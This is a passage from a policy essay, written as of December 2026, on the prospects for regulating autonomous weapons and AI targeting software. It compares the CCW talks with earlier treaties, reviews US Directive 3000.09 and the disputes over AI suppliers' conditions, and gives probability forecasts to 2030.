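The mine treaty fits the AI debate well in one respect, because it draws a line by type of target and the ICRC wants a similar line for autonomous weapons. The treaty bans mines that a person sets off but not mines designed for vehicles. However, an army can count and destroy mines, whereas a software update could turn a drone with terminal guidance into an autonomous weapon, so an inspector would learn little from counting drones. Investigators can also tell from an injury that a mine caused it, but a bombed house looks the same whether software or an officer proposed it as a target.

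Cluster munitions are the best precedent for a war leading quickly to a treaty. Israel scattered them over southern Lebanon in the last days of its 2006 war with Hezbollah, and the UN estimated that up to a million bomblets failed to explode. That November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo the following February to start separate talks, which produced a treaty in May 2008, 21 months after the war.

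The Convention on Cluster Munitions contains an exemption that matters for AI. It excludes weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Several European armies already owned artillery shells of this kind. The negotiators therefore wrote an exemption that suited existing weapons, and they counted a munition's ability to find its own target in its favour.

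The ban on blinding lasers covers one use of a general technology. Armies kept their laser rangefinders and gave up only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, which was easy because no army depended on them. Terminal guidance can no longer be banned that early, because both sides in Ukraine already use it routinely. The comparison still partly holds for weapons that select people as targets, because confirmed cases are rare, but armies value these weapons more than they valued blinding lasers.

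Wars can also lead countries to abandon weapons bans. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

### The case that the wars will strengthen regulation

The war in Lebanon led to a treaty in 21 months, and the war in Gaza and the attacks on Kyiv might do the same. Before the November conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. The attacks on Kyiv a fortnight later gave campaigners a vivid example.

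Public opinion would probably support a ban on the most autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and how much autonomy the AI had. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

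The same survey gives campaigners less reason for hope about software like Lavender. Jungherr and colleagues describe the public as "conditionally permissive" towards military AI, with unease concentrated on fully autonomous killing. People who saw more risks in AI were somewhat more supportive of its military use, though the researchers had expected them to oppose it. Some may think their own country has to have the technology because it is dangerous. The survey took place in January 2026, before the war against Iran, so opinions may have changed since.

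The argument from Lebanon is weakest on attribution. Unexploded bomblets lay in fields where anyone could photograph them, but to show that targeting software caused a death, an investigator usually needs the army's own records. The wars also give governments far from the fighting more reason to want rules, and governments that expect an invasion more reason to keep every weapon. This could produce stricter rules that fewer governments accept.

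### A text from Geneva by 2028

The experts in Geneva have until 2028 to draft an instrument, which any party can block. A weak text has a fair chance of being adopted. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and that Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours of the talks because they feared leaving with nothing, and they will face the same pressure in 2028.

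Supporters of strong rules can also use the veto. In 2011 about 50 governments rejected a weak CCW protocol on cluster munitions because it would have permitted weapons that the 2008 convention banned. They could do so because they already had a better treaty. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons don't have one yet, so they are more likely to accept a weak text.

The CCW's record gives little reason to expect a binding protocol. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a report in *The Guardian* that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is nearly right, since its only protocol after 1996 deals with clearing explosives left behind by wars. Negotiating time is also short. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan by the Peruvian ambassador Elmer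 Schialer for 15 negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028. The conference did not adopt the plan, which would have offered only as many days as the experts had already spent on their last report.

The CCW has no inspectors, so an instrument would at most have governments report on their own weapon reviews. Armies that rely on terminal guidance will not accept a text that forbids it. The simplest way to satisfy everyone is to require human control that is "appropriate" to the circumstances, which each army could interpret according to its existing practice.

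### A treaty without the main military powers

After the November conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would have to pursue rules elsewhere. They could hold their own conference, as Norway did, or ask the General Assembly for a mandate. The Assembly voted in December 2016 to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. The following July, 122 states adopted the treaty, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

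The participating governments would decide the text, by a vote if necessary. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests that many states could join, though not all of them would go ahead without the major powers. The new Geneva mandate also gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028.

Such a treaty could require its members to report what kinds of target their weapons may select and to keep records for an inspector. It would not give anyone access to Russian or American software, and it would affect countries outside the treaty only indirectly, through stigma. The stigma created by the convention on cluster munitions, which the United States never joined, affected an American company in peacetime more than it affected the American government when it was supplying an army at war. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped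 making cluster munitions in 2016, but the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023, when Ukraine was short of artillery shells.

Without the heaviest users in the negotiations, the drafters could adopt the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. They would probably still have to permit terminal guidance if they wanted Ukraine or many NATO members to join, much as the cluster munitions treaty allowed certain European shells.

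### National rules and weapon reviews

Each government writes its own rules, so they can quickly become stricter or looser. The most detailed public example is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends or, if it can't, will stop or request further instructions. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially.

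These are stricter and more specific requirements than anything that governments have agreed on in Geneva. But the directive leaves four large gaps:

- Weapons with terminal guidance skip the senior review if an operator selects their targets.
- So do supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as missiles.
- The directive does not apply to systems that aren't weapons, which apparently leaves out targeting software like Maven.
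- The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

The waiver matters most during a war, when commanders can nearly always claim an urgent need. The directive also does not ban weapons that target people. Just Security takes it to mean that the American armed forces do not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. The text supports the weaker conclusion that such weapons need senior approval.

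Outsiders can hardly check whether any weapon has received that approval. In March 2019, more than six years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review (DefenseScoop, 2023). DefenseScoop (2026) still called the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. Congress gets more information because a December 2024 law requires yearly reports, until 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys.

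In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September 2026 and review it every year after that. CSIS notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle. Yearly reviews could let the Pentagon close gaps quickly, but they also give it a regular chance to rewrite the rules to fit what its forces did in the last war.

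Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced people's ability to exercise judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a wider argument in Washington over whether the safeguards were adequate, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that senators moved to set their own rules.

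The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to use autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth proposed the command in October and that two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it. A new command will want weapons quickly, so the number of waivers it requests would be a good measure of how seriously the Pentagon takes its own reviews.

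Other national rules are vaguer. British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes.

### Conditions set by buyers, exporters and AI companies

A purchase contract can set stricter requirements than the law. A ministry buying drones could require that they attack only after an operator confirms the target, demand a record of each confirmation, and test every new version of the software before paying for it. No other route allows such thorough checks, because the buyer can inspect the weapon itself. But the buyer also chooses the conditions, and an army that wants autonomous target selection will ask for it. Sellers could also insist on human control, though Ukraine's published export conditions do not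 require it.

AI companies have tried to set their own limits, with little success in the United States. A policy that Hegseth ordered in January 2026 requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions".

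Trump's June memorandum made this kind of resistance riskier for companies. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, including contracts in which those companies are only subcontractors. Exceptions can last no longer than a year.

The government reasonably argues that soldiers cannot rely on software that its maker might switch off during a battle, and that in a democracy elected officials should decide how the army fights. The weakness of "any lawful use" is that the law sets no minimum time for checking a target and does not specify what the officer must look at. If companies cannot add such limits, somebody else has to. A company can still refuse to sell, but a competitor may take the contract. Suppliers have more freedom with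 foreign armies, as Microsoft showed when it cut off some services to Israel's Unit 8200.

### What "a human approves each attack" would allow

If governments agreed on a rule that a human must approve each attack, an officer in Gaza who listens to a man's voice for 20 seconds and then approves the target would comply. So would a Ukrainian pilot who selects a truck on a screen just before jamming cuts the link. If the drone flies at 100 km/h, nobody can stop it during the 18 seconds it takes to cover the last 500 metres.

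Both cases pass, although the pilot has seen his target and the officer may know almost nothing about the one he approves. Requiring that a person be able to stop the weapon until impact would not help. The drone would fail that test, but so would an ordinary artillery shell, and the officer's 20-second check would still pass.

More specific rules separate the two cases better. The numbers in the table are examples, not proposals from any government.

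| Rule | Gaza-type target list | Drone with terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A human approves each attack | Passes | Passes |
| Time: ten minutes per target, using evidence that did not come from the software | Fails at 20 seconds | Fails, unless the rule exempts targets the operator can see |
| Target type: software may not select people | Passes, because an officer makes the selection | Passes, because the pilot makes the selection |
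| Area: the weapon must strike within 1 km of the place a person approved | Usually passes, because the strike goes to a known address | Passes |
| Duration: approval expires after 30 minutes without a new check | Fails if officers last located the person seven hours earlier | Passes |
| Logs: the army records what the person saw, for how long and what they decided | Can pass, but the records would expose 20-second checks | Can pass, with the video and the time of lock-on |

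The time rule has the largest effect on the target list, but the requirement to look at separate evidence is more important because it would have made an officer ask who was carrying the phone. Ten minutes for each of 37,000 names comes to about 6,200 hours, so ten officers would need 77 working days instead of fewer than three. But a hundred officers could finish in eight days, and any of them could meet the time rule by leaving a file open while doing something else.

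Limits on area and duration do little in either case, because they are meant for weapons that search for targets on their own. Beskrestnov said one Russian program makes a jammed drone over Kyiv search for targets until its fuel runs out, which these limits would forbid.

The word "attack" also needs a definition. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, operators chose the final target groups, but Just Security reports that the drones could prioritise targets themselves and continue without a radio link. One approval might cover a single bomber or every bomber on the airfield. The American directive partly answers this by allowing an operator to select a particular formation of tanks, but not a general type, such as every tank of a certain model.

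Keeping logs is probably the most useful rule in the table, because without logs nobody can enforce the others. An inspector wouldn't need to read them all. If 5 per cent of approvals broke the rules, checking 60 randomly chosen logs would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. An army could falsify its records, but it would have to do so systematically and in advance.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) suggests a different test for which systems need extra oversight. A system would qualify if it helps to make or inform decisions about lethal force and depends on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places. This would apply whether or not a person was in the loop. The test would cover both Lavender and many drones with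 terminal guidance, so an army could not escape oversight by changing a system's label. It would leave out older weapons like the Harpy, and it does not specify what standard the systems it covers must meet. The rules in the table could supply one.

### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

The probabilities below are the author's judgement as of 5 December 2026. All of them refer to the end of the year.

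| Event | By 2028 | By 2030 | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW parties adopt any instrument on autonomous weapons | 35% | 50% | Russia accepts a draft in 2027 without reopening agreed passages |
| CCW parties adopt a binding protocol | 4% | 8% | Russia and the United States both accept the word "protocol" |
| Governments begin negotiating a treaty elsewhere | 25% | 45% | A government offers to host, or the General Assembly sets dates |
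| A treaty negotiated elsewhere opens for signature | 5% | 25% | States agree on voting rules and a first draft |
| The United States, Russia and China all join a ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Under 1% | 2% | Washington and Beijing publish a joint text |
| A binding international rule sets minimum checks for targets that software proposes | 1% | 3% | A treaty draft covers decision-support software |
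| An army publishes a rule requiring officers to record how they checked each AI-proposed target | 25% | 45% | Defence ministries ask for approval logs when they buy software |
| A government openly defends as lawful its use of weapons that select people by themselves | 30% | 50% | Officials name such a weapon and explain its legal review |

Negotiations on a treaty outside the CCW have about a 45 per cent chance of starting by 2030, most likely after a disappointing result in Geneva in 2028. If they start, they have perhaps a 55 per cent chance of producing a treaty in time, since the talks on mines and cluster munitions both took less than two years. Multiplying the two gives about a 25 per cent chance of such a treaty. Adding the small chance of a CCW protocol brings the probability of some binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2030 to about 30 per cent.

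National record-keeping is more likely than an international rule because a country can adopt it without any other country's consent, and the records help its own army. Developers need to know when officers rejected the software's suggestions, and commanders need to find out why a strike went wrong. Publishing the rule is harder, so the estimate is below 50 per cent.

The last forecast matters most for norms. No government has yet made that legal case, although Russian state media already praise such drones. If a government openly defends the practice and few others object, lawyers will have much better evidence that states accept it than any of the four wars has provided.

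Published predictions about these rules rarely include probabilities. Løvold reports that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, said the Geneva outcome would "drag out discussions for years with no meaningful solution in sight". He is probably right about binding rules from the CCW, but too pessimistic if a non-binding text with specific checks would count as meaningful. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, senior American defence leaders have said the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Reports of Russian drones that choose their own targets make it easier for those leaders to argue that this has happened.

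The chance of a treaty outside the Geneva talks by 2030 might rise to about 40 per cent if an autonomous weapon killed dozens of civilians and investigators recovered software or logs proving that it had selected them as targets. Campaigners would then have evidence comparable to the bomblets in Lebanon. A Russian attack on a NATO country would lower the chance, probably to below 15 per cent, because many of the European governments that such a treaty needs would be trying to acquire autonomous weapons.
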